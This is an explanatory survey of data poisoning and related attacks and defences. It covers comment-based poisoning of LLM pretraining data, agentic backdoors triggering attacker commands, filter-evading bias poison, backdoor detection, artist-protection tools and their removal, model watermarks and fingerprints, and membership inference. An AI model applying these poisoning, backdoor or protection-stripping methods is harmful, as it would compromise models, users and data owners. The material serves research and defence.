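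Most training text for language models comes from ordinary web pages, where an attacker may be able to post comments without owning the site. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often such comments would end up in the training data. They used archived pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, rather than live sites. They replaced existing comments with test comments and ran the pages through the cleaning steps used for the OLMo 3 models.

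| Condition | Share that meets it |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The program that extracts the text keeps the test comment | 71.9% |
| The page passes the rule-based, language and quality filters | 5.5% |

Multiplying the three gives about 0.13%, which is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in the same collection (0.067%). At that rate, getting 250 documents into the data would take roughly 190,000 attempts, which is feasible for someone who automates the posting.

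The filters remove most pages, but they don't seem to detect the poison. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for poisoned pages, a difference Graf and colleagues don't consider significant. Advertisements, another way to put text on other people's pages, failed because the text extraction never captured them.

The estimate of 190,000 is probably too low for a real attack. Graf and colleagues point out that some sites with visible comments may block automated posts. The calculation also combines texts of very different lengths, since the 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens and the test comments averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens. Some developers now also have a language model rewrite web pages before training, which in one test removed gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of false claims. On the other hand, developers of open models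 publish their filters, so an attacker could choose pages likely to pass.

### What later training removes

Graf and colleagues also trained models on comments that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. They checked how often a model gave a higher probability to a new sentence favouring the promoted company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. When the poisoned comments made up 0.001% of the training tokens, their largest model did so 63.7% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so the poison was about 520,000 tokens, or about 10,000 comments. At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker would need around eight million attempts to place that many.

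Instruction tuning, the training on example conversations that follows pretraining, removed much of the effect. The table shows how much a larger dose, 0.1% of the tokens, raised the preference for the promoted company, in percentage points:

| Parameters | Before instruction tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 |

The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, and the largest kept less than 15%. If the trend continued, comment poisoning would hardly affect the opinions of a large finished model.

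In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend with a backdoor. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text of three models, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command the attacker chose. When the trigger was a piece of ordinary text, the model with 0.6 billion parameters issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 13.1% of prompts, the model with 1.7 billion on 51.9% and the model with 4 billion on 92.7%. A rare string worked much less well as a trigger, reaching 10.5% with the largest model.

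The difference may come from what the clean data contain. The many ordinary questions and answers in instruction tuning could weaken a general preference. The trigger never appears in them, so, as with the weight w, little in the training counteracts the backdoor. That would explain why a backdoor lasts longer, but not why larger models keep it better. The two studies also used different poisoned data, and Graf and colleagues tested no model larger than 1.3 billion parameters.

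Hu and colleagues' main attacks used about 500,000 documents. They also tried 250, in five runs on models of up to 4 billion parameters, and none of the finished agents issued the command. Intermediate amounts of the rare-string poison gave erratic results in single runs. With 50,000 documents, the 1.7-billion-parameter model issued the command on 20.8% of prompts, but the largest model, which trained on more text, did so on only 0.8%. With 2,500 documents, the largest model issued it on 1.4%. Although 250 documents can make a model write gibberish at the end of pretraining, there is no evidence that so few can control a finished agent.

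### Poison that lowers overall quality

The share of poison matters much more when the attacker wants to reduce a model's overall accuracy, because clean records then counteract the poisoned ones. Suppose a model estimates an average from clean records that are all 0 and poisoned records that are all 10. If the poisoned share is s, the estimate is 10s, and its squared error on clean data is 100s². Cutting the share tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%, therefore reduces the error a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 0.0001.

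Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, proved that this square law generally holds for small shares of poison if the loss varies smoothly around the best parameters. Near that point the loss is almost flat, so a shift proportional to s costs only about s². But language models didn't follow the law. The team trained models with between 135 million and 1.3 billion parameters, with and without poison, and measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. It was close to

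Δ = C · sᵃ

The exponent a was usually not a whole number, and it changed with the model's size and during training. If a were 1.5, cutting the share tenfold would reduce the damage about 32-fold.

Halder and colleagues suggest that the law fails because much of what a model learns comes from rare examples. Giving extreme examples less weight limits the effect of poison but also loses some of that information, so the best compromise depends on how much poison there is. They proved that this tradeoff produces fractional exponents in a simplified regression model. Their extension to language models relies on assumptions they haven't confirmed.

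A developer can dilute poison that causes general damage by collecting more clean data, but this does little against a backdoor. Ordinary tests also detect general damage but often miss backdoors. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models of Hu and colleagues averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for their unpoisoned counterpart.

### Testing a training process with planted poison

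A developer can find out how vulnerable a training process is by poisoning a trial run with something harmless. The X-ray company might put a small grey square in the corner of some healthy chest images, label them "pneumonia", and train on them together with its 40,000 ordinary images. It needs three measurements:

- attack success: how often the model answers "pneumonia" when the square is on a new image of a healthy chest;
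- clean accuracy: how often it is right about healthy chests without the square;
- near-trigger accuracy: how often it is right about healthy chests with a similar mark, such as a grey circle.

The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Poisoned images | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Near-trigger accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 92% | 91% |
| 20 | 11% | 92% | 90% |
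| 100 | 88% | 92% | 64% |
| 500 | 99% | 92% | 89% |

The first row shows how often an unpoisoned model would give the wrong answer anyway. Clean accuracy doesn't change, so the company's usual tests would miss the backdoor. With 100 poisoned images, the model reacts to the circle as well as the square, and someone might discover the backdoor by accident. With 500, it has learned the exact trigger. Souly and colleagues similarly found that near-trigger accuracy for the German backdoor fell after poisoning and then recovered during clean training, which made the backdoor harder to find.

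The company should repeat each run with several random seeds. In the agent experiments, success for the 1.7-billion-parameter model ranged from 24% to 84% across three seeds. The company should also measure at the end of the training process, because later training can make a backdoor more effective. The largest agent's backdoor worked on 30% of prompts after pretraining and on 92% after the first stage of clean training, which had taught the model the format in which it receives tasks.

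Next, the company tests its filters. One employee plants the poison, and another, who doesn't know what it looks like, runs the usual checks for duplicates, odd images and doubtful labels. If the attacker planted 2,000 poisoned images and the checks remove 90% of them, the remaining 200 are more than enough for a backdoor. The company should therefore report how many poisoned images get through and train again on the filtered data. It should also look at the clean images it loses. A filter that discards 2% of them removes 800, which may include images of the rarest conditions.

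A company that can't afford a full-size trial run has to use smaller models. Their results may not predict how the large model will behave, since the two studies of later training reached different conclusions about whether size helps or hurts. The company should also destroy the poisoned models afterwards so that nobody releases one by mistake.

### Looking for a backdoor in a finished model

Someone who downloads a model can't inspect its training data. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored language models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, to test whether a defender could recover the trigger. The defender can see the parameters and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no clean version of the model to compare it with.

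The simplest method did best. It tested about 24,000 tokens individually on some 150 prompts and ranked them by how often they caused the unwanted behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. But the trigger was always among the candidates, which a real defender couldn't guarantee. Testing 24,000 single tokens takes 3.6 million runs of the model, while testing every pair would take about 86 billion.

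Gradient-based searches never recovered the trigger, but they found other text that caused the same behaviour, which is easy to do in a fragile model. In one case, 97% of the random candidates changed the model's answer, so it meant nothing that the trigger ranked first. Hughes and colleagues could rule out most of the false candidates by measuring how each one changed the link between the input and the parameters involved in the behaviour.

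No method found every backdoor, but a defender can sometimes find one without knowing the exact trigger. A backdoor trained on various names for one American politician also responded to the names of two others in up to 97% of tests. Some backdoored models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, differed from those of clean versions by as much as 10 points, though a defender without a clean version may not know what score to expect.

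### Poison that survives filtering

Filters look for something odd in the data, so they can miss poisoned samples that look normal. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) made fine-tuning data that made models favour a target, such as the United Kingdom, although the texts didn't visibly mention or praise it. Of the 11 defences they tried, the main filters caught every sample of an older attack that used a strange word as its trigger. None of those filters caught more than 5.8% of the new poisoned samples, about the rate at which they flagged clean data.

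The attack worked even when defenders knew everything about it. GPT-4.1 named the United Kingdom as its favourite in 50% of test questions after the team removed a random tenth of the data, in 56% after they used a filter that was given the method and the target, and in 44% after another model reworded every answer. A classifier trained on samples of the poisoned data stopped the attack for one of four targets.

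In the main experiments behind these results, every training example was poisoned. Success depended on the share of poisoned examples, not their number: the attack worked about as well with 2,000 out of 5,000 as with 4,000 out of 10,000. This differs from the result with 250 documents, perhaps because a general liking has no trigger to separate it from the clean examples. The danger is therefore greatest for a developer who takes a whole dataset from an untrusted source, and mixing in data from elsewhere should reduce it.

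Questioning the trained model can also help. When Draganov and colleagues asked models directly about their preferences, a judge found something wrong in every test of the poisoned models, but also in 30% of tests of a clean one. The audit tool Petri barely distinguished the poisoned models from the clean one. Both methods did poorly when a poisoned model showed its preference only after a trigger.

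### Tracing harmful records and honest mistakes

If a model makes a strange error, its developer can ask which training records contributed to it. Leaving out each record and retraining would answer the question, but it takes too long. A cheaper method uses gradients. A training step of size h on one record changes the loss on a test input by approximately

−h · (gradient for the training record) · (gradient for the test input)

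where both gradients are with respect to the parameters. If they point in similar directions, the record helps with the test input, and if they point in opposite directions, it does harm.

For the two-feature model, the product of the gradients is

(p − y) · (p′ − y′) · (x₁x′₁ + x₂x′₂ + 1)

where the marks (′) refer to the training record. Take the test input (0.6, 0.4) in class 1 and the training record (0.7, 0.3). The model gives the record a probability of 0.646 for class 1. If its label is 1, the product is 0.23, and a step of size 0.1 lowers the test loss by 0.023. If someone has labelled it 0, the product is −0.42, and the same step raises the test loss by 0.042. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought to neural networks in 2017, refine this idea by accounting for how the other records hold the parameters in place.

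The calculation is the same whether an attacker chose the wrong label or a clerk made a mistake. If the X-ray company ranks its training images by how much they contributed to a wrong diagnosis, the top of the list may contain poisoned images, honest mistakes or both. To trace a backdoor, the company needs an image that activates it, since the model may classify ordinary test images correctly.

Another method looks for wrong labels without starting from an error. The company splits its images into five parts and predicts the labels in each part with a model trained on the other four, so that no prediction comes from a model that has memorised the image's label. Suppose images labelled "pneumonia" get an average probability of 0.80 for pneumonia. If an image labelled "healthy" gets 0.85, above that average, a radiologist should check it. Using a separate average for each class keeps the method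 from flagging too many images when the model is generally overconfident about a class.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller applied this method to ten widely used test sets in 2021 and had people review the labels it flagged. About half of the flagged labels were wrong, so a developer who deleted them all would discard about as many correct labels as wrong ones. The researchers estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels in an average test set were wrong, and about 6% in ImageNet's validation set.

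Wrong labels in a test set can affect which model looks best. Reviewers confirmed 54 wrong labels among the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. The best undefended model on that test has an accuracy of 99.50%, so its predictions differ from only 50 labels. When models are this accurate, one might rank higher on the leaderboard by reproducing the labellers' mistakes.

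## How owners use the same techniques to protect data and prove copying

Owners of data and models can run the same searches as attackers to keep a model from learning their data or to prove that somebody used their data or model.

### Making images useless for training

In adversarial training, the inner search looks for the change to an image that raises the loss most. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, turned that search around:

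min over θ of the average of [ min L(θ, x + d, y) over all changes d within the budget ]

The owner trains a network for a few steps, alters every image with PGD steps that lower the image's loss, and repeats. Training on an image with a very low loss hardly changes a network's parameters. In the two-feature model, for example, the gradient for every parameter contains the factor p − y, which is −0.426 for the record (0.6, 0.4) in class 1. With a budget of 0.15, the owner can move the record to (0.75, 0.25), where the factor is −0.321, about a quarter smaller. The owner can adjust thousands of pixels in an image, so its loss can fall almost to zero. The owner can also add the same faint pattern to every image in a class. A network then learns to recognise the pattern, which ordinary photographs don't contain.

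Altering each CIFAR-10 training image separately, with changes limited to 8/255, lowered a network's accuracy on ordinary test images from 94.77% to 19.93%. Adding one pattern per class instead lowered it to 16.42%.

Ordinary adversarial examples can do even more damage as training data. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) used PGD to attack a trained network and kept the correct labels on the altered images. A new network trained on these images was right 6.25% of the time on CIFAR-10, worse than guessing. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 66.56% to 1.45% when the attack pushed the images in each class towards one particular other class. The cause seems to be the useful but non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described. A dog image altered so that the attacked network classifies it as a cat contains faint cat patterns but is still labelled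 "dog", so the new network learns to classify real cats as dogs. When Fowl and colleagues relabelled the altered CIFAR-10 images with the classes the attacked network assigned to them, accuracy rose to 75.69%.

Huang and colleagues had found that adversarial changes made separately for each image didn't prevent learning. They used 20 attack steps, while Fowl and colleagues used 250 and allowed for the random cropping and flipping common in training, which may explain why the results differed.

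These large drops in accuracy require the owner to alter the entire training set. When Huang and colleagues altered only 80% of it, the network reached 86.85% accuracy, slightly above the 84.30% it reached when trained on the unaltered 20% alone. The altered images contributed little, but they didn't stop the network from learning from the others. That may be enough for someone who only wants to stop a model from learning from their own data. In a face recognition test, Huang and colleagues protected 50 people among more than 10,000. The model recognised the protected people in 16% of ordinary photographs and everyone else in 86%. But it could still judge fairly well whether two photographs showed the same protected person, because it had learned from other people how faces differ.

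A trainer can recover much of the lost accuracy with adversarial training, which brought CIFAR-10 accuracy back to 79% for unlearnable examples and 83.01% for a version of the adversarial ones. To counter this, *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) introduced changes that keep the loss low even after an attack, so a model learns little from the data even with adversarial training.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, found that simply starting from a pretrained network often defeats the protection. They took a network trained on ImageNet and trained it further on protected images:

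| Images used for further training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 84.10% | 55.73% | 90.96% |
| Unlearnable examples | 61.82% | 55.53% | 37.55% |
| Robust unlearnable examples | 74.46% | 55.22% | 76.45% |
| BAIT, their own method | 14.40% | 20.77% | 14.37% |

A pretrained network already recognises shapes and textures, so it needs the artificial patterns less. BAIT makes the patterns harder to ignore. For example, it adjusts the pattern for "cat" until the network labels even an image of a dog "cat" when the pattern is added to it.

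### Glaze and Nightshade

Many artists worry less about classifiers than about image generators that imitate their style after further training on a few of their pictures. These generators compress a picture into a shorter list of numbers and learn from that list. Glaze, a free tool from the University of Chicago, changes the picture slightly so that its numbers resemble those of a picture in another style. In the survey reported in *Glaze* (2023), 92% of artists found the changes small and 93% considered the protection successful.

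Nightshade, from the same group, is designed to damage the generator itself. For example, it can alter pictures of dogs so that a model trained on them draws cats when asked for dogs. Fewer than 100 such pictures could corrupt what the generator Stable Diffusion XL produces for a prompt. *Nightshade* (2023) presents the tool as a way to encourage developers to negotiate licences for the pictures they train on.

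### The protector has to act first

An attacker can study a finished model before choosing an input, but someone protecting data has to alter a picture before the trainer chooses a method, and can't revise the change once the trainer has downloaded the picture. The trainer can also study the protection tool, which has to be public for ordinary people to use it.

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, tested how this order of moves affects Fawkes and LowKey, two tools that alter photographs of faces. An ordinary face recognition model misidentified protected users 55–77% of the time, compared with 8% for unprotected users. The researchers then ran the tools on other people's photographs and trained the model to treat the altered and original versions alike. Its error rate for protected users fell to the average user's. This training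 is easier than ordinary adversarial training because the changes are fixed and don't adapt to the model.

Trainers could also wait for a newer model. An update of Fawkes from April 2021 worked on every test photograph against the model it was designed for, but failed against a newer model published a month before the update. Users of the original version couldn't regain their privacy by switching. If they had protected half their pictures with each version, the recognition error rate was only 6%. A single unprotected picture online was enough to break the protection. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that people need laws against intrusive face recognition rather than better tools. Their tests used curated photographs of celebrities, with one protected person at a time, which may have helped the trainer, but in any test the trainer would still act after the user.

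The same problem affects artists. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested Glaze and two similar tools on the work of ten artists. They showed people pairs of generated images, one from a model trained on protected art and the other from a model trained on unprotected art, and asked which was better or closer to the artist's style. People would choose the image from the model trained on protected art half the time if the protection had no effect, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

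The most effective way to remove the protection was to add noise to a picture and have another model redraw it. For each of the three tools, people then chose the imitation based on protected art more than 40% of the time for the median artist. Even when nobody tried to remove Glaze's protection, they chose it 30% of the time, whereas the tool's original evaluation implied at most 10%. A slightly different training script seems to explain the difference. The judges were online workers because most of the artists whom Hönig and colleagues approached were reluctant to take part. Artists might notice differences that these workers missed, although the workers may be more like the people who buy art.

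The Glaze team thanked the researchers and released a version with stronger protection against the noise method. They replied that this method also removes details of the original, especially in textured art, and that flat, smooth styles are more vulnerable. They also rejected the view that imperfect protection is worse than none. They pointed out that virus scanners and spam filters are imperfect too, and that artists can update their tools and protect their pictures again.

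Glaze is only partly like a spam filter, which protects a mailbox from the time it is updated, because updating Glaze can't change the copies that people have already downloaded. The update may still protect new pictures for a time, which helps artists who must post their work to find customers. The tool does the most harm to artists who would otherwise have kept their pictures offline.

In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) used the public tools to make examples of protected pictures and trained a model to recognise and remove the changes. The model detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and flagged no clean ones. Many artists would be satisfied if developers only discarded the pictures they detected, but removing the changes makes the pictures usable again. According to the researchers' LightShed summary, people had downloaded Glaze and Nightshade more than 8.8 million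 times. The researchers say they want to help develop defences that withstand such methods.

Artists also have no easy way to tell how well a particular picture is protected. In *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, Kang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested six protection methods at nine strengths on 300 artworks and found that the same setting protected some far better than others. Their tool, PATINA, runs a short trial of protection on a picture, predicts the effect of every setting and recommends the weakest one that should be sufficient. They defined sufficient protection as the level at which people judged about half of the imitations to have lost the style or become unusable. By one measure of style, 17.8% of artworks fell short of that level when all had the same setting, compared with 3.8% when PATINA chose the settings and the protection was equally visible on average. Among the quarter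 of artworks that were hardest to protect, the share fell from 48.4% to 3.0%. Few artworks reached the level at any setting when an imitator used a strong method to remove the protection, but PATINA can still warn the artist before the picture goes online.

### Recognising a copied model

An owner who can't prevent copying may still be able to prove it. One way is to use a fingerprint, which is a set of inputs that the original and its copies classify the same way but independently trained models classify differently. For the two-feature model, (0.15, 0) is such an input. The original gives it a score of −0.2, and the copy that an attacker computed from rounded answers gives it −0.14, so both assign it to class 0. The independent model with the score 1.4x₁ − 1.3x₂ − 0.1 gives it 0.11 and assigns it to class 1. Agreement on one input is weak evidence of copying, but agreement on a long list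 of them would be hard to explain any other way.

For neural networks, the owner can use adversarial examples, but many of these also mislead independent networks. Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2021) therefore trained both copies and independent models, and searched for adversarial examples with a high value of

(share of copies misled) × (1 − share of independent models misled)

An adversarial example that misleads 95% of copies but also 80% of independent models scores 0.19, while one that misleads 90% of copies and only 10% of independent models scores 0.81. The fingerprints perfectly separated copies, including distilled ones, from independent models (an AUC of 1.0), while earlier fingerprints reached only 0.63.

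Owners can also plant a backdoor as a watermark. Adi and colleagues (2018) trained a network on abstract images with randomly chosen labels in addition to its ordinary data. With ten classes, a model trained independently has a one-in-ten chance of matching each label, so it will match 30 or more out of 100 about once in 40 million cases. The owner has to commit to the images and labels in advance, for example by filing an encrypted record. Otherwise a dishonest accuser could search for adversarial examples on a rival's model and present them as evidence of copying. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2024) showed that accusers could cheat this way under several prominent schemes.

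Adi and colleagues found that their watermark survived fine-tuning if they had planted it from the start of training. The poisoning experiments described above suggest that a watermark's survival varies in language models, since later training removed some backdoors and strengthened others. An owner therefore has to test whether a watermark survives the kinds of training a copier is likely to use.

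Distillation is a greater problem, because a copier who doesn't query the model with the watermarked images won't collect its answers to them. Jia and colleagues (2021) trained a network to use the same internal features for watermarked and ordinary images, so that a student model that learns to classify one kind also tends to learn the other. They could claim ownership with 95% confidence after fewer than 100 queries to a copy.

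People who copy a model can also try to hide the evidence. Nasery and colleagues (2025) designed attacks against ten recent fingerprinting schemes for language models and bypassed all of them while keeping the models useful.

### Marks and traces in training data

A provider can mark its model's answers instead of the model itself. A secret key divides a language model's vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the model slightly favours the green ones. A student model trained on its answers picks up some of this preference. Suppose half of the vocabulary is green, and a model that was not trained on these answers produces green tokens half the time. If the tokens are independent, that model would produce 560 or more green tokens in 1,000 about once in 12,000 tests. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) cites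 evidence that such traces are detectable even when only 5% of the training text carries the mark.

The watermarks survive ordinary distillation, but a determined copier can remove them. Pan and colleagues (2025) did so by rewording the teacher's answers to target the watermark, or by counteracting the preference in the student's output. The second method preserved what the student had learned.

Dataset inference compares how a suspect model responds to the owner's training records with how it responds to similar records that the owner kept private, so the data doesn't need to be marked. Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (2021) used the distance from each record to the model's decision boundary, which tends to be larger for training records. Averaging over many records makes even a weak effect detectable. If training increases the distance by 0.1 on average and individual distances have a standard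 deviation of 1, a comparison of 50 records of each kind has a standard error of 0.2, which is too large to show the effect. With 5,000 of each, the standard error is 0.02. Maini and colleagues found stronger effects in their experiments, and 50 training records were enough for more than 99% confidence, including against distilled copies. But Szyller and colleagues (2022) found that the method could wrongly identify a model as stolen when it was trained on different records from the same source, and that a thief could hide a copy with adversarial training.

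### What counts as proof

All of these methods depend on showing that a model built without copying would be unlikely to behave as the suspect model does. To measure a test's false positive rate, one would train many models without the disputed data but otherwise in the same way as the suspect, and run the test on each. Zhang and colleagues argue that outsiders can't do this for a large commercial model. They don't know the rest of its training data or exactly how the developer trained it, and they couldn't afford to repeat the training.

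Comparing the disputed text with other text is a poor substitute. Newer articles may differ in subject and vocabulary, as the blind tests of Das and colleagues showed. An owner can reduce this difference by comparing articles published just before and just after data collection ended. But the developer may have copied that website a year earlier, before any of those articles existed, and the stated end date may also be wrong.

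Comparing a finished article with its unpublished drafts keeps the author and subject the same, but the article may be more polished, and a model might prefer it for that reason alone. Publication also affects what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on the books would still assign a higher probability to the version with "Harry Potter", because so much other text mentions that name.

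Random marks solve the problem of comparison. Suppose a publisher prepares 1,000 versions of an article that differ only in a hidden random string, and draws one of them to publish. Later, it ranks all 1,000 by the suspect model's loss. If the model never trained on the published version, its ranking has nothing to do with the draw. For N equally likely versions,

P(the published version is among the first k) ≤ k/N

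A model that was not trained on the published version would therefore rank it first at most once in 1,000 draws. The proof requires no retraining or assumptions about the model's design, but the draw must be truly random and the string must be one that nobody has a reason to repeat elsewhere. People have less reason to repeat a string hidden in a web page's code than a memorable phrase.

A single document may leave too faint a trace, as Banaei and colleagues found, so a publisher should mark many. For each of 200 articles, it could prepare two versions and flip a coin to decide which to publish. If the model has a lower loss on the published version in 130 cases, the probability of a result at least that strong by chance is less than 1 in 60,000. Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025) made a similar comparison in *STAMP*, using reworded and watermarked versions of a text. They detected test sets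 that appeared only once in the training data and made up less than 0.001% of it.

A publisher should name the model and the test in advance. If it checked 100 models that weren't trained on its articles, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of a false accusation, it would have about a 10% chance of making at least one. A test that finds no marks doesn't clear the developer, since cleaning the data may have removed the marks but kept the articles.

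Zhang and colleagues also accept the extraction of long passages as evidence. If all plausible continuations are equally likely, the chance of a false accusation is roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of continuations. With 100 prompts and a million continuations, that is one in 10,000. Real continuations are seldom equally likely, so the evidence is stronger for long, unusual passages than for stock phrases.

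The X-ray company can apply the same idea without giving hospitals wrong diagnoses. For each image, it flips a coin and raises or lowers the probability it returns by 0.01, leaving probabilities near 0.5 alone so that no label changes. If a competitor's product appears later, the company sends it 50,000 of the images whose probabilities were shifted and counts how often the product's probability differs from the company's original one in the direction of the shift. An independently built product would match the direction about 25,000 times, and the chance of it matching 25,600 times or more is less than one in 20 million. The company should first check that the shifts show up in a copy it trains itself, because 0.01 may be too small for a copy to learn. The test can't detect a competitor who trained only on the labels.

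## How attacks and repairs affect one another

Fingerprinting a model with adversarial examples relies on a weakness that adversarial training reduces. If the X-ray company trains its classifier to resist altered images, its old fingerprints may no longer identify copies, according to Duddu, Szyller and Asokan's survey *SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks* (2023). The training also produces a new model, so the company's earlier membership and poisoning tests were run on a model it no longer sells. Even if one version passes every test, an attacker may combine two attacks that the company tested only separately.

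### Robust models and membership inference

The clearest conflict is between robustness and privacy. In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) ran membership tests on models trained with six defences. Three train on adversarial examples, as PGD training and TRADES do, and the other three minimise a proven upper limit on the loss within the perturbation budget.

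Song and colleagues tried the simple test based on the model's confidence in the record's true class, and also tried attacking the record first and using the model's confidence in that class afterward. The table shows how often the best test was right on equal numbers of members and non-members. Yale Face contains photographs of 38 people, and Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing. The last column compares how far each test beat guessing.

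| Data | Ordinary model | Most exposed robust model | Increase in the attacker's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale Face | 55.85% | 76.05% | 4.5 times |
| Fashion-MNIST | 57.12% | 64.49% | 2 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.43% | 75.67% | 3.5 times |

The maximum on Yale Face came from a provable defence, and the other two maximums came from PGD training. PGD training also roughly doubled the attacker's advantage on smartphone motion data, so the effect isn't limited to images.

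Ordinary training pushes a model to be right on each training record. Robust training extends this to every input within the budget around that record, so each record also influences the model's predictions for nearby inputs. To check this, Song and colleagues left out 60 CIFAR-10 images, ten at a time, and retrained the models. Leaving images out changed the robust model's confidence in them more than it changed the ordinary model's.

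This extra stability often fails to carry over to new images. The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 96.08% of attacked training images but only 46.61% of attacked test images. An attacker could therefore guess "member" whenever PGD fails to change the answer, and would be right with probability

½ + (0.9608 − 0.4661)/2 ≈ 0.747

This is almost as good as the best test in the table. Increasing the training budget from 2/255 to 8/255 raised the best test's accuracy from 66.54% to 75.67%. Larger networks also leaked more.

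The effect depends on the model fitting its training data. On Fashion-MNIST, models trained with the three provable defences leaked less than ordinary models, but they classified only 75–90% of their training images correctly. When Song and colleagues used one of these defences to train a model on a fifth of CIFAR-10, which it could fit, the membership test was up to 78.50% accurate, compared with 71.50% for an ordinary model.

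A developer can also narrow the gap between a model's behaviour on training and test data. Song and colleagues added a penalty that makes a network treat ordinary and attacked images more alike. On Fashion-MNIST, the penalty reduced the membership test's accuracy from 64.49% to 51.49% and raised accuracy under attack from 68.06% to 78.65%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary images by about four points. On Yale Face, the attacker's advantage was still more than twice that for an ordinary model. They left open whether the conflict is unavoidable.

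Duddu and colleagues cite a later proof that more training data reduces this leakage. Recent robust networks, trained on millions of generated images and stopped before they overfit, may therefore leak less than those of 2019. However, *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) reports that outliers remain vulnerable even in models that generalise well. Song and colleagues reported only average attack accuracy, not the share of training examples identified at a low false-positive rate.

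### Robustness and reconstruction

Robust training may also make model inversion easier. Mejia, Gamble and colleagues (2019), in *Robust or Private?*, started with a grey image and changed it to raise a CIFAR-10 network's score for "bird". An ordinary network classified the image as a bird within 3 steps, though the image showed mostly repeated patterns. An adversarially trained network of the same design took 1,136 steps, and the result looked much more like a bird. The search on the ordinary network ends early because almost any starting image has an adversarial example close to it. Adversarial training removes many of these examples.

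The robust network's reconstructions were also closer on average to the nearest training image, at a distance of 82.4 compared with 97.1. But Mejia and colleagues tested only one fully trained robust network and judged the reconstructions mostly by eye.

How one judges the pictures turns out to matter a great deal. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, reconstructed faces from face recognition models with white-box access and a generator of realistic faces. They then used a separate classifier to check whether each face showed the right person:

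| Attacked model | Correct according to an ordinary classifier | Correct according to an adversarially trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 82.3% | 46.3% |
| Adversarially trained | 43.0% | 90.1% |

Both columns refer to the same reconstructions. Adversarial training halves the leakage as measured by the ordinary classifier, but doubles it as measured by the robust one. A third measure, the distance to the real photographs inside a face recognition network, doesn't settle the matter, because it was 0.806 for the undefended model but 0.758 for one adversarially trained model and 0.849 for another. Asking people whether they recognise the faces would give better evidence than any of these measures.

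There is stronger evidence that some defences against inversion make models less robust. In *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) could predict leakage under three such defences almost perfectly from the models' accuracy with and without attacks. They then trained ten networks, five of them with an added reward for relying on faint, non-robust features. The reward reduced the share of recognisable reconstructions from 84% to 6.5%. The defended models they compared differed in robustness only at budgets below 1/255, and all had a robust accuracy of zero at about 8/255.

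Some other defences had seemed to escape this tradeoff only because the attack was poorly tuned. When Smith and colleagues changed the attack's loss function and made its steps ten times larger, the share of faces recovered against one defence rose from 10.5% to 69.2%.

### Poison that exposes other people's records

An attacker who can add training data can make somebody else's record easier to detect. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the majority label of the k closest training records, shows how. Suppose k = 3 and the attacker wants to know whether a certain healthy chest X-ray is in the data. They add three records:

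- a copy of the X-ray labelled "healthy";
- a copy labelled "pneumonia";
- a nearly identical image labelled "pneumonia".

If the original is in the data, the three closest records are the original and the two exact copies, and two of the three are labeled "healthy". If it isn't, the three closest records are all the attacker's, and two are labeled "pneumonia". The classifier's answer on that X-ray therefore reveals whether it was in the data.

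*Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) adapted the idea to neural networks by adding copies of the target image, all with the same wrong label. The network learns the wrong label from these copies, but the correctly labelled original, if present, raises its confidence in the correct one. Adding correctly labelled copies would not help, because the network would then be confident whether or not the original was present. For one picture of a ship, the network's confidence in the correct label without mislabelled copies was at least 99.98%, whether or not it had trained on the picture. With 16 mislabelled copies, it was between 0.4% and 28.5% if the picture was in the data and at most 2.4% if it wasn't.

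On CIFAR-10, adding eight copies to the training data raised the share of training-set members identified from 7% to 59% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The attack did the most harm to images that had been safest. Among the 5% hardest to detect, four copies raised the share identified from 0.1% to 43%. A patient with an ordinary X-ray may therefore be safe from someone who only queries the model but not from a hospital that also supplies training images.

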